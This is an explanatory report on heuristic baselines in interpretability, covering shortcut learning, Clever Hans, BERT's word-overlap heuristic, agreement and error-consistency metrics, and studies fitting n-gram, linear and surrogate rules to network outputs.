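# Simple heuristics as baselines for explaining a neural network's decisions

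## What it means to explain a network's decisions by a simple rule

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. No programmer specifies how it should reach a decision, and researchers can't simply read its method from the trained network, so they propose explanations and test them. The simplest explanation is usually a heuristic, a rule that uses only one or a few easily computed features of the input. Such rules often predict a large share of a network's decisions, but it is harder to determine whether the network reaches those decisions in the way the rule describes.

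Natural language inference is the task of judging whether sentence A implies sentence B. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". A reader can tell by working out who saw whom, but a rule that ignores grammar and answers yes whenever every word of B occurs in A gives the same answer. The rule also answers yes for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the correct answer is no.

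McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether networks trained on this task answer as the word-overlap rule would. One was BERT, a language network from Google, which they trained on the 392,702 sentence pairs in the MNLI collection. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test pairs. They then gave it 30,000 new pairs in which every word of B occurs in A. The correct answer was yes for half of these pairs and no for the other half. BERT answered yes to about 93% of the new pairs, based on an average of the accuracies the paper reports.

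Someone who remarks that the overlap rule "explains" BERT could mean any of three things.

The remark could mean that the rule solves the task, which one can check against the data without running a network. Among the MNLI training pairs in which every word of B occurs in A, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on about 89% of them. They built their new set of pairs so that the rule is right on exactly half. The rule as stated applies only to pairs with this word overlap, which make up well under 1% of the MNLI training pairs.

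Or it could mean that the rule predicts the network's answers. Testing this means comparing the rule's answers with the network's rather than with the correct ones. A rule can predict a particular network very well even if it does the task badly. On the new pairs, for example, the rule matches BERT about 93% of the time but is right only 50% of the time.

The most ambitious reading is that the network uses the rule, meaning that somewhere between input and output BERT computes whether the words of B occur in A, and its answer depends on that computation. The 93% does not establish this. The overlap rule always gives yes on the new pairs, so any other tendency to answer yes to sentences of that kind would match BERT exactly as well. BERT's score on ordinary MNLI pairs shows that it does not answer yes to everything, but some other trait of the new sentences, such as their shortness, could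 still cause its yes answers. McCoy and colleagues accordingly write that the behaviour is "consistent with" the networks having adopted the heuristic.

### What lies between input and output

To say that a network "computes" something, one needs names for its parts. The smallest unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

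a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is typically a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes activations from the layers before it, and the last layer produces the output. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations differ for every input, so we look in the activations for traces of how the network handled a particular input.

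Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them, over many examples, to reduce the error. The error depends only on the network's outputs, not on how it computes them. If word overlap gives the right answer on nearly all the relevant training pairs, weights that implement word overlap have nearly as low an error as weights that implement grammar, so training does little to move the network from one to the other.

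Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each token in a sequence into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the sequence and running again. A researcher can also use these probabilities to find out which of two options a model "decides" on, by posing the question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

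One such question spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Opper AI tested 53 models, and only five correctly answered "drive" across repeated trials. The rule "walk if it is near" fits the failures well. Li and colleagues explain that the five successes don't show that those models reasoned about where the car needs to be, because a model could also answer "drive" as the safe reply to every question of this form. Asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that took into account that the car had to be there in the first question should switch to "walk". They add that even this result would describe only the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

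A network's internals are hard to study directly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*), so one cannot expect to find a neuron that responds only to word overlap. Researchers have two main tools for studying the internals. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to find out whether a property of the input, such as word overlap, can be read from them. An intervention changes something inside the network, such as an activation, to find out whether the decision changes.

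### Clever Hans and the naming of shortcut learning

Even before computers, people suspected that an impressive performance might have a simple basis. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions about sums, dates and spelling by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a long series of tests, and his book *Clever Hans* reports them trial by trial.

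Pfungst had numbers shown to the horse on cards. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. Hans was then fitted with large blinders. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but only two times out of 35 when he certainly could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and worked out which cue the horse was using. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number, he unknowingly jerked his head up by a barely visible amount. Hans tapped while the questioner was bent forward and stopped when his head jerked up.

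This rule solves the task if the questioner knows the answer. It also predicts the horse's behavior, including his failures when he wore blinders. The case is so convincing because Pfungst then produced the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14, following the questioner's posture instead of the arithmetic. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. Pfungst could only change what the horse saw, but researchers studying a network can change its activations as well as its input.

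Machine learning has its own such stories, told under various names, including the "Clever Hans effect". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that they were all instances of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. Later work, such as *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), credits them with coining the term.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Test pictures made the same way can't show which rule the network uses, since each rule gets them all right. When Geirhos and colleagues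 moved the objects to other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by location.

This report distinguishes between cues, heuristics and shortcuts. A cue is a feature of the input that is easy to compute, such as where the object sits in the picture, how far away the car wash is, or whether the words of B occur in A. A heuristic is a rule that decides from one or a few cues and is wrong on some inputs of the task. A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but fails when conditions change, though Geirhos and colleagues also use the word for a rule built on such a cue. For example, word overlap is a cue, and "yes if every word of B occurs in A" is a heuristic. For a network trained on MNLI, word overlap is also a shortcut, because it is correlated with the correct answer in the training pairs but not in other pairs. Many cues keep working when conditions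 change, so not every cue is a shortcut.

### Why start from the simple rule

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. If prediction is part of the test, a one-line rule can serve as a minimum standard, called a heuristic baseline. An explanation that takes months of work on the network's internals should predict more of its outputs than the rule does.

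One possible explanation of BERT's answers on the new pairs is that it works out the grammar of both sentences and answers correctly. This explanation predicts BERT's answer whenever BERT is right, which is about 55% of the time on these pairs, while the overlap rule predicts 93% of BERT's answers. On MNLI's ordinary test pairs, the first explanation predicts 84% of BERT's answers, and the overlap rule applies to few of the pairs. Which explanation predicts better depends on the inputs, so a percentage means little unless the inputs are specified.

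BERT answered no to the remaining 7% of the new pairs, and about four in five of those answers were correct. If these answers had been random, they should have fallen about evenly on both halves of the set. Something other than overlap was therefore affecting some of them, and a richer explanation would be useful if it could predict which ones. The baseline helps by showing which answers still need explaining.

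Geirhos and colleagues also recommend simple baselines, but for a different purpose. Their baseline is a model that attempts the task without the information the task is supposed to require, such as one that answers questions about a film it has never received as input. For natural language inference, earlier researchers built models that predict the label far better than chance from sentence B alone. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* as a sign that popular datasets allowed shortcuts. Such a result shows that a simple rule solves the dataset to some extent, but one still has to measure whether a given network answers as the rule does.

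The recommendation draws on a maxim that Geirhos and colleagues adapt from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones account for what they do. In their version, researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This seems right as a rule about who has to supply the evidence, but it isn't evidence that the simple explanation is true. Nor would the failure of the simple explanation show that the network works as a person does. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. A person might just add and carry, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

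The difference between predicting a network and describing how it works matters most when the network is used in new conditions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The rule "positive if the scan comes from a hospital with many cases" would also match a fair number of a second classifier's answers, even if that classifier examined the lungs, because sick patients are concentrated in those hospitals. The two classifiers might be difficult to tell apart on scans from the original hospitals, but only the second would still have its cue at a new hospital.

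A network that uses a rule will fail where the rule fails, so the rule can be used to predict its failures. But a network that only agrees with the rule on familiar inputs may behave differently on others, and predictions based on the rule will then include errors that don't happen or miss errors that do. Lee and colleagues make the same point about benchmark scores, noting that two models can behave identically even though one uses sound computation and the other uses brittle heuristics.

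## How to measure the fit between a rule and a network

The simplest measure of fit is raw agreement, the share of inputs on which the rule and the network give the same answer:

agreement = inputs with the same answer / all inputs

The word-overlap rule matched BERT's predictions on 93% of McCoy and colleagues' new sentence pairs, but this figure is raw agreement. Predicting yes for every pair would have given the same score.

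A rule should therefore be compared first with the network's commonest output. If the network gives its commonest answer on a share m of the inputs, always predicting that answer scores m, and the rule's gain over this baseline is

gain = (agreement − m) / (1 − m)

The gain is 1 if the rule predicts every answer, 0 if it does as well as the baseline, and negative if it does worse. For a network that answers yes 60% of the time, a rule with 90% agreement has a gain of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The overlap rule has a gain of zero on the new pairs, but this isn't evidence against the rule, because all of those pairs have the overlap.

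Rules with adjustable weights need tougher comparisons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For each model, they fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression that multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. After its weights were fitted on 400 problems, the surrogate matched 80.4% of the choices on 100 others. Much of that accuracy doesn't depend on the fitted weights. A rule that weighs all attributes equally was 11% less accurate, and a rule that only counts the attributes on which each option is better was 17% less accurate. Only the gap between the surrogate and the equal-weight rule is evidence that the models weigh some attributes more than others.

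A network's inconsistency also limits the score. Freedman and Toni posed each problem twelve times, varying the order of the options and attributes, and two answers from the same model to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that gives one answer per problem can't match all of a model's answers when they vary, so it can't score 100%.

### Agreement expected by chance

Two decision-makers that are usually right will usually agree, even if their methods differ. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly in English and 95 in Spanish. Even if it misses different questions in each language, it answers 90 correctly in both.

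Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to correct for this. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures as people do. For each input, they recorded only whether each of the two was right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

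c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same inputs. On a task with two possible answers, the rule and the network give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, so c_obs is their raw agreement.

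Suppose that on such a task the network is right 90% of the time and the rule 80%. With independent errors they would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of inputs. If they actually agree on 85%, then κ = (0.85 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.42. These figures fix how 1,000 inputs divide up:

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 775 | 125 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
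| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two accuracies limit how high κ can go, so 0.42 is not as low as it may seem. The rule makes 100 more errors than the network, so they must disagree on at least 100 inputs. Agreement therefore can't exceed 90%, and κ can't exceed 0.16/0.26 ≈ 0.62. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that researchers have often compared systems with very different accuracies and so found low scores that were partly unavoidable.

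Klein and colleagues also offer a way to interpret κ. If one system copies the other's response on some share of the inputs and responds independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied when the two systems have equal accuracies. Otherwise, κ is that share times a correction factor. In the example, the score would be 0.42 if the network followed the rule on about 34% of inputs and used an independent method with 95% accuracy on the rest. Other processes could produce the same table.

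The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, with repeats allowed, and recompute κ each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. They recommend at least 1,000 inputs and accuracies near 75%, and no higher than 90%. κ is zero if only one system is perfect, and undefined if both are, because there are then no errors to compare.

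The choice of baseline can completely change the conclusion about how well a rule fits a network. On McCoy and colleagues' new pairs, the overlap rule is right half the time, so its expected agreement with BERT is 50% and κ is (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86. This κ is high because nearly all of BERT's errors are on pairs the rule also gets wrong, those whose correct answer is no. But the rule's gain over the most common output is zero, because always predicting yes would match BERT just as well. Always predicting yes would also get the same κ, so reporting only the 0.86 would hide the rule's lack of gain over that baseline.

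### More than two possible answers

Error consistency has a flaw on multiple-choice tasks, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two systems that are always wrong in different ways would appear to agree perfectly. Their replacement counts only identical answers. For questions with k options, it assumes that independent systems spread their errors evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, so the expected agreement becomes

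c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

With two options, this is the formula above. Goel and colleagues also have a version for probabilities, which replaces the observed agreement with the chance that the two systems would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 51% no longer counts as identical to one that gives it 99%.

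A blunter method is to keep only the inputs that both systems get wrong and measure how often their answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for 71 language models on four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but on average the pairs matched about 60% of the time. The same calculation works for a rule and a network, and shows whether the rule predicts which mistake the network makes as well as where it makes one. It is useless for questions with only two options, because two wrong answers always match.

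### Scoring the network's errors separately

In the worked example, the rule predicts 85% of the network's answers. A rival explanation, that the network always answers correctly, predicts 90%. The rival has higher raw agreement but predicts none of the network's 100 errors, while the rule predicts 75. If the rule's errors were independent of the network's, it would predict about 20.

A rule should have a separate score on the inputs the network gets wrong. When a network is accurate, most of its answers are correct ones that any decent rule would also give, so they do little to distinguish one explanation from another. An error is informative because the correct method would not have produced it.

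The score on errors isn't enough either. On a two-way task, a "rule" that always gives the wrong answer would match all the network's errors. One also needs the rule's score on the network's correct answers, here 775 out of 900, or 86%. Another useful measure is how often the network shares the rule's errors. The rule is wrong on 200 inputs and the network makes the same error on only 75 of them, so someone who used the rule to forecast the network's failures would be right about three times in eight. On the other 125, the network must be doing something other than following the rule.

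### Graded outputs

A network's answer usually comes with a number, such as the difference between the log-probabilities it gives to two options. Reducing this to yes or no discards information about how close the decision was. For graded outputs the usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the rule accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the network's output on input i, ŷᵢ is the rule's prediction of that output, and ȳ is the average output. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, so it serves as the baseline, just as always predicting the most common output does for yes-or-no answers. A held-out R² includes only inputs not used to fit the rule. It can be negative, because a rule fitted to one set of inputs can predict worse than the average does on another.

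To compare two rules, one can take the difference between their R² values, but this doesn't show whether they account for the same variance. For that one fits a model that includes the cues of both and calculates a partial R²:

partial R² of B given A = (R² of A and B together − R² of A) / (1 − R² of A)

The partial R² of rule B given rule A is the share of the variance left unexplained by A that B explains. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much simple cues explain beyond the variable that determines the correct answer. Suppose A alone has an R² of 0.70, B alone 0.80, and the two together 0.85. B then explains 0.15/0.30 = 50% of the variance A leaves unexplained, while A explains only 0.05/0.20 = 25% of what B leaves unexplained, so neither rule is redundant, but B is the better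 one to start from.

### Why a high fit can leave the mechanism open

Suppose rules A and B give the same answer on 95% of ordinary inputs, and a network computes B exactly. Rule A then matches the network's answers on 95% of these inputs, although the network doesn't compute A. Out of 1,000 test inputs, the rules differ on only 50, so the other 950 can't show which rule the network computes. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this problem. If both rules answer yes half the time, A's chance-corrected agreement with the network is still (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

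Anyone who tested both rules would prefer rule B, which fits at 100%, but a researcher who hadn't thought of B would probably be satisfied with rule A and attribute the remaining 5% to noise. The choice is harder in practice because real networks rarely match any rule perfectly. If the network departs from B at random on 10% of inputs, B fits at 90% and A at 86%. With 100 test inputs, the comparison would depend on the roughly five inputs where the two rules disagree.

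The same problem arises when comparing whole networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, note that networks with high test accuracy must mostly agree with each other on ordinary test images. They imagine a network that gives answers similar to a person's but distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

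One way to compare candidate models is to make inputs on which they disagree. A study of human vision did this by starting from an image of random noise and adjusting it until, for example, one network classified it as a 7 and another as a 3. Any answer a person gives is then evidence against at least one of the two networks as a model of human vision. The same method works for rules. Fifty inputs chosen because rules A and B disagree on them do as much to decide between the two as 1,000 ordinary inputs.

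Conflict cases can separate two rules only if the rules disagree somewhere. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in order by different steps but always produce the same result, so comparing outputs can't show which one a system uses. In their view, similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) also argues that a language model's good fit to human choices doesn't show how people made those choices.

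### What inflates a fit, and what to do about it

A rule can score well even if the network ignores the rule's cue, because that cue may be correlated with one the network uses. Suppose a network uses cue B and ignores cue A, which has a correlation of 0.9 with B. If B accounts for 90% of the variance in the network's output and the rest is noise, a regression on A alone has an R² of 0.81 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73. Partial R² can expose the problem by measuring how much of the remaining variance each cue explains when added to the other. Adding A to B explains none of it, while adding B to A explains (0.90 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 63%. But this check works only if the researcher has thought to measure B.

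It is better to design the inputs so that the cues vary separately. Freedman and Toni partly did this by keeping only problems in which each option was better on at least one attribute, because almost any sensible rule predicts the choice when one option is better on everything. They also removed cues from the input. In 314 cases, a model named a different attribute as most important from the one the surrogate identified. Deleting the surrogate's attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. A change in choice after deletion is better evidence than fit that the choice depends on the attribute, but it doesn't show how the model processes that attribute.

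Fit also rises when a researcher chooses the rule after seeing the output. If ten rules answer yes or no by tossing a coin, then on about 99.9% of inputs at least one of them will match the network, so a researcher who picks the best rule separately for each input can report a nearly perfect fit. Real rules show the same effect to a lesser degree. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), agreement is 57% for one fixed rule and 78% for the best of 378 rules at each token. Choosing one rule for the whole test set inflates the score less. The best of 1,000 coin-tossing rules would match a network on about 66 of 100 inputs, but on only about 50 of the next 100.

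Researchers should choose the rule on one set of inputs and score it on another. If different inputs call for different rules, the method of choosing between them must use only the input and be fixed before the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends two further safeguards. The first is to correct for the number of rules tried. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The second safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. If the search finds a rule that fits this network about as well, the original fit is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

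Finally, a rule can fit well simply because the test inputs resemble those used to find it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly, then simplified them by compressing some of their internal activations. The simplified models raise the same issue as cue-based rules because researchers study both in place of the original network. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, a version whose compressed activations kept only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. Another kind of simplification departed from the original by doing slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

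Agreement between a rule and a network should be scored separately on original and altered inputs, because a single average would hide any gap between the two. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) does this when comparing two models. For a rule, the score on altered inputs is the harder test. Some alterations should break the usual link between the rule's cue and the correct answer, because a network that solves the task properly will also appear to follow the rule wherever that link holds.

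## Studies that fit simple rules to ordinary outputs

The easiest way to look for a simple rule is to record a network's outputs on ordinary inputs, such as new text of the kind it trained on, and search for the rule that best matches them. Researchers have tried this on models that predict text, image classifiers, and models that judge other models' answers. Reported match rates go as high as 98%, but they depend heavily on how the researchers chose the rule and how far the network's training had gone.

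### N-gram rules for predicting the next token

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Long before neural language models, programs predicted the next token by looking up the last few tokens in a collection of text and counting what had followed them. Nguyen wanted to know how often a neural language model makes the same prediction as these counts. He trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and took the counts from the same stories. The model had 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

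Each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. Take the context "the tired dog". A rule that keeps all three words counts what follows "the tired dog" in the training stories. A rule that drops "tired" counts what follows "the dog". A rule with a wildcard in the middle counts what follows "the brown dog", "the old dog" and every other phrase of that form. The rule's probability for a token t is then

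R(t) = matches followed by t / all matches

Leaving out duplicates, there are 378 such rules.

To pick a rule for a given token, Nguyen first runs the model. He then compares the model's probabilities p with each rule's probabilities q, using the distance

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The best rule for a token is the one with the smallest distance, and it can differ from token to token. The last step checks whether the best rule and the model have the same most probable token. In one held-out story, a character called Roxy "loved to climb", but the model's top choice in place of "climb" was "play". The best rule matched a full stop, then any token, then "loved to", and its top choice was also "play", so it made the same error as the model.

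Nguyen ran this on 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens in all, and repeated it with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of the model's top choices that each method matched.

| Method | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed back-off rule | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71.1 | 58.3 |
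| Best of all 378 rules | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| The token that actually came next | 69.6 | 54.9 |

The abstract's figures are slightly higher, at 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia, because they use a different distance measure to choose the rule, the largest gap on any single token.

The back-off rule in the first row needs only the input. It finds the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text, and counts what followed it. The second row adds no new rules, because the back-off rule already picks from the same unbroken runs. The rise from 56.7% to 65.6% therefore comes entirely from choosing the run after seeing the model's output. The further rise to 78.0% comes partly from having more kinds of rule and partly from having more rules to choose among after seeing the output, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

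Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would match all of the model's top choices. To show that his rules do better than that, he also reports the average distance between the rule's probabilities and the model's, which falls from 0.466 for the back-off rule to 0.274 for the best of 378 rules. This is only partly reassuring, because adding rules can never increase the smallest distance, so some fall was guaranteed. At 0.274, more than a quarter of the probability is also still on the wrong tokens.

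The back-off rule is the heuristic baseline to use, and it predicts the model's top choice 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. Guessing that the model's top choice is the word that actually comes next in the story would be right more often, 69.6% of the time, but that guess uses information that isn't in the input.

In Nguyen's terms, the rules describe the model's predictions but don't explain them. An explanation would give reasons why a particular rule fits, and so make it possible to say in advance when it will. Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the copies made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually fitted them well, even if the context was rare in the training stories. Agreement between the copies therefore helps to identify predictions that some rule will fit, but it doesn't show which rule to use.

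The fit hardly changed with model size. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the best-of-378 figure rose from 77.9% to 78.2% on TinyStories and from 63.8% to 65.0% on Wikipedia, although the larger models were clearly better at predicting the text. Extending this result to current models would be risky, because they are far larger and do much more than continue a story. Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules.

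### Word frequency and the stage of training

During training, the distance between Nguyen's TinyStories model and the best rules using four tokens or fewer first fell and later rose, while the distance to rules using six or seven tokens kept falling. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tracked such changes in far more models, using one formula for every word instead of choosing a rule for each one.

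They examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint they recorded the probability the model gave to one word in each of about 78,000 sentences, none of which had been in its training data, and fitted a linear regression:

log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log frequency + b₂ · log 5-gram probability + b₃ · similarity

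Frequency is how common the word is overall. The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it, estimated from shorter sequences when the full one never occurs. Similarity is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, with each word represented by a list of numbers (an embedding).

According to the paper's abstract, these three heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance. That is the highest value any model reached, and it came early in training. Each model's R² peaked between 0.86 and 0.98, when the weight on word frequency was largest. While that weight was climbing, the weight on 5-gram probability was around zero or slightly negative. A model is easy to describe at this stage because it has learned which words are common but little about how the preceding words change the odds.

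After the peak, R² fell sharply and then more slowly. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters. In the largest models it ended lower, though never below 0.5. For a fully trained model, then, three heuristics explain more than half of the variance, which is a lot for such a short formula but far less than 98%.

The fall was steepest in the largest Pythia models, which by then had begun to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues. A follow-up by Michaelov and Levy (2026), *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, uses the same idea to explain why very good language models are worse than weaker ones at predicting how long people spend on each word. The models that predict reading time best are those whose probabilities correlate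 most with n-gram probabilities.

All three predictors were in one regression, so each weight estimates that predictor's effect with the other two held fixed. This matters because one version of the similarity measure correlated with word frequency at almost 0.7. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the analysis with n-gram counts from text the model hadn't trained on, with a different set of embeddings, and on about 39,000 held-out words. None of these changes affected R² much. Frequency still had a positive weight with the 5-gram term included, so the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest.

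The regressions had no predictor for grammar or for word order more than four words back, so some of the effect credited to similarity, for example, could come from an omitted cue. The R² values can't be compared with Nguyen's percentages. Michaelov and colleagues predicted how much probability a model gave to the word that occurred, which varies partly because some words are more common than others. A formula could capture this variation well and still often fail to predict the model's top choice.

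### Linear classifiers and image networks

Researchers had already seen that image classifiers behave simply early in training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. A linear classifier chooses its answer by checking whether a weighted sum of the input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, passes a threshold.

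Their measure uses mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. I(F; Y) is how much the network's answer reveals about the label. I(F; Y | L) is how much it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The difference,

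μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. If the network always gives the same answer as the linear classifier, the second term is zero and μ equals I(F; Y).

The linear classifier can't account for more information about the label than its own predictions provide. Suppose the two labels are equally common and each model is equally accurate on both. The predictions of a network that is right 90% of the time then provide 0.53 bits about the label, and those of a linear classifier that is right 75% of the time provide 0.19 bits. The linear classifier can therefore account for at most 0.19/0.53, or about 36%, of the network's success. Earlier in training, when the network is also only 75% accurate, the linear classifier could account for all of it.

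Nakkiran and colleagues tracked networks during training on four two-way tasks, such as sorting handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 or telling animals from objects in photographs. They say a linear classifier explains almost all of the network's performance until the network matches its accuracy. At that point, the linear classifier explained between 74% and 80% of the performance. A comparison classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random explained between 2% and 52%. The 52% came from the digit task, where the linear classifier explained 79%, so the evidence is weaker there than on the other tasks.

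On three of the four tasks, the researchers trained the linear classifier on the correct labels rather than the network's answers, so the match can't be the result of fitting the classifier to the network. On the fourth task, several linear classifiers did about equally well, and the researchers chose the one that best fitted the network.

As training continued, the networks became more accurate while μ stayed level, so they had kept what they shared with the linear classifier and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar but less tidy sequence when they compared an 18-layer network, which reached over 90% accuracy on a harder task, with small networks of two, four and six layers.

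A linear classifier is too weak a baseline for a fully trained image network. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge proposed a stronger one, called BagNet. It scores each small patch of a photograph separately for evidence of each class, then averages the scores over all the patches, ignoring their positions. A deep network scores the patches, so only the way BagNet combines them is simple. With patches of about 32 by 32 pixels, it put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. High accuracy on ImageNet evidently doesn't require using the overall shape of an object.

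Brendel and Bethge also reported that BagNets resembled standard networks in their errors and in which parts of an image affected the answer. This is evidence about the networks as well as the task, but later work weakened the evidence from errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, who introduced error consistency, found that image networks with quite different designs make very similar errors. If most pairs of networks share errors, sharing them with a BagNet is weak evidence that a network works patch by patch.

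### Recent models choosing between described options

For newer language models, the best fits come from artificial choices. Freedman and Toni's surrogate matched an average of 80% of choices between drugs, policies and software tools, but the figure varied widely. It was 89% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with its reasoning mode on, and 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B choosing software. In a further test with hospitals described by six attributes, the surrogate matched 85% of choices by GPT-5-mini and 89% by Qwen3-14B, both without reasoning.

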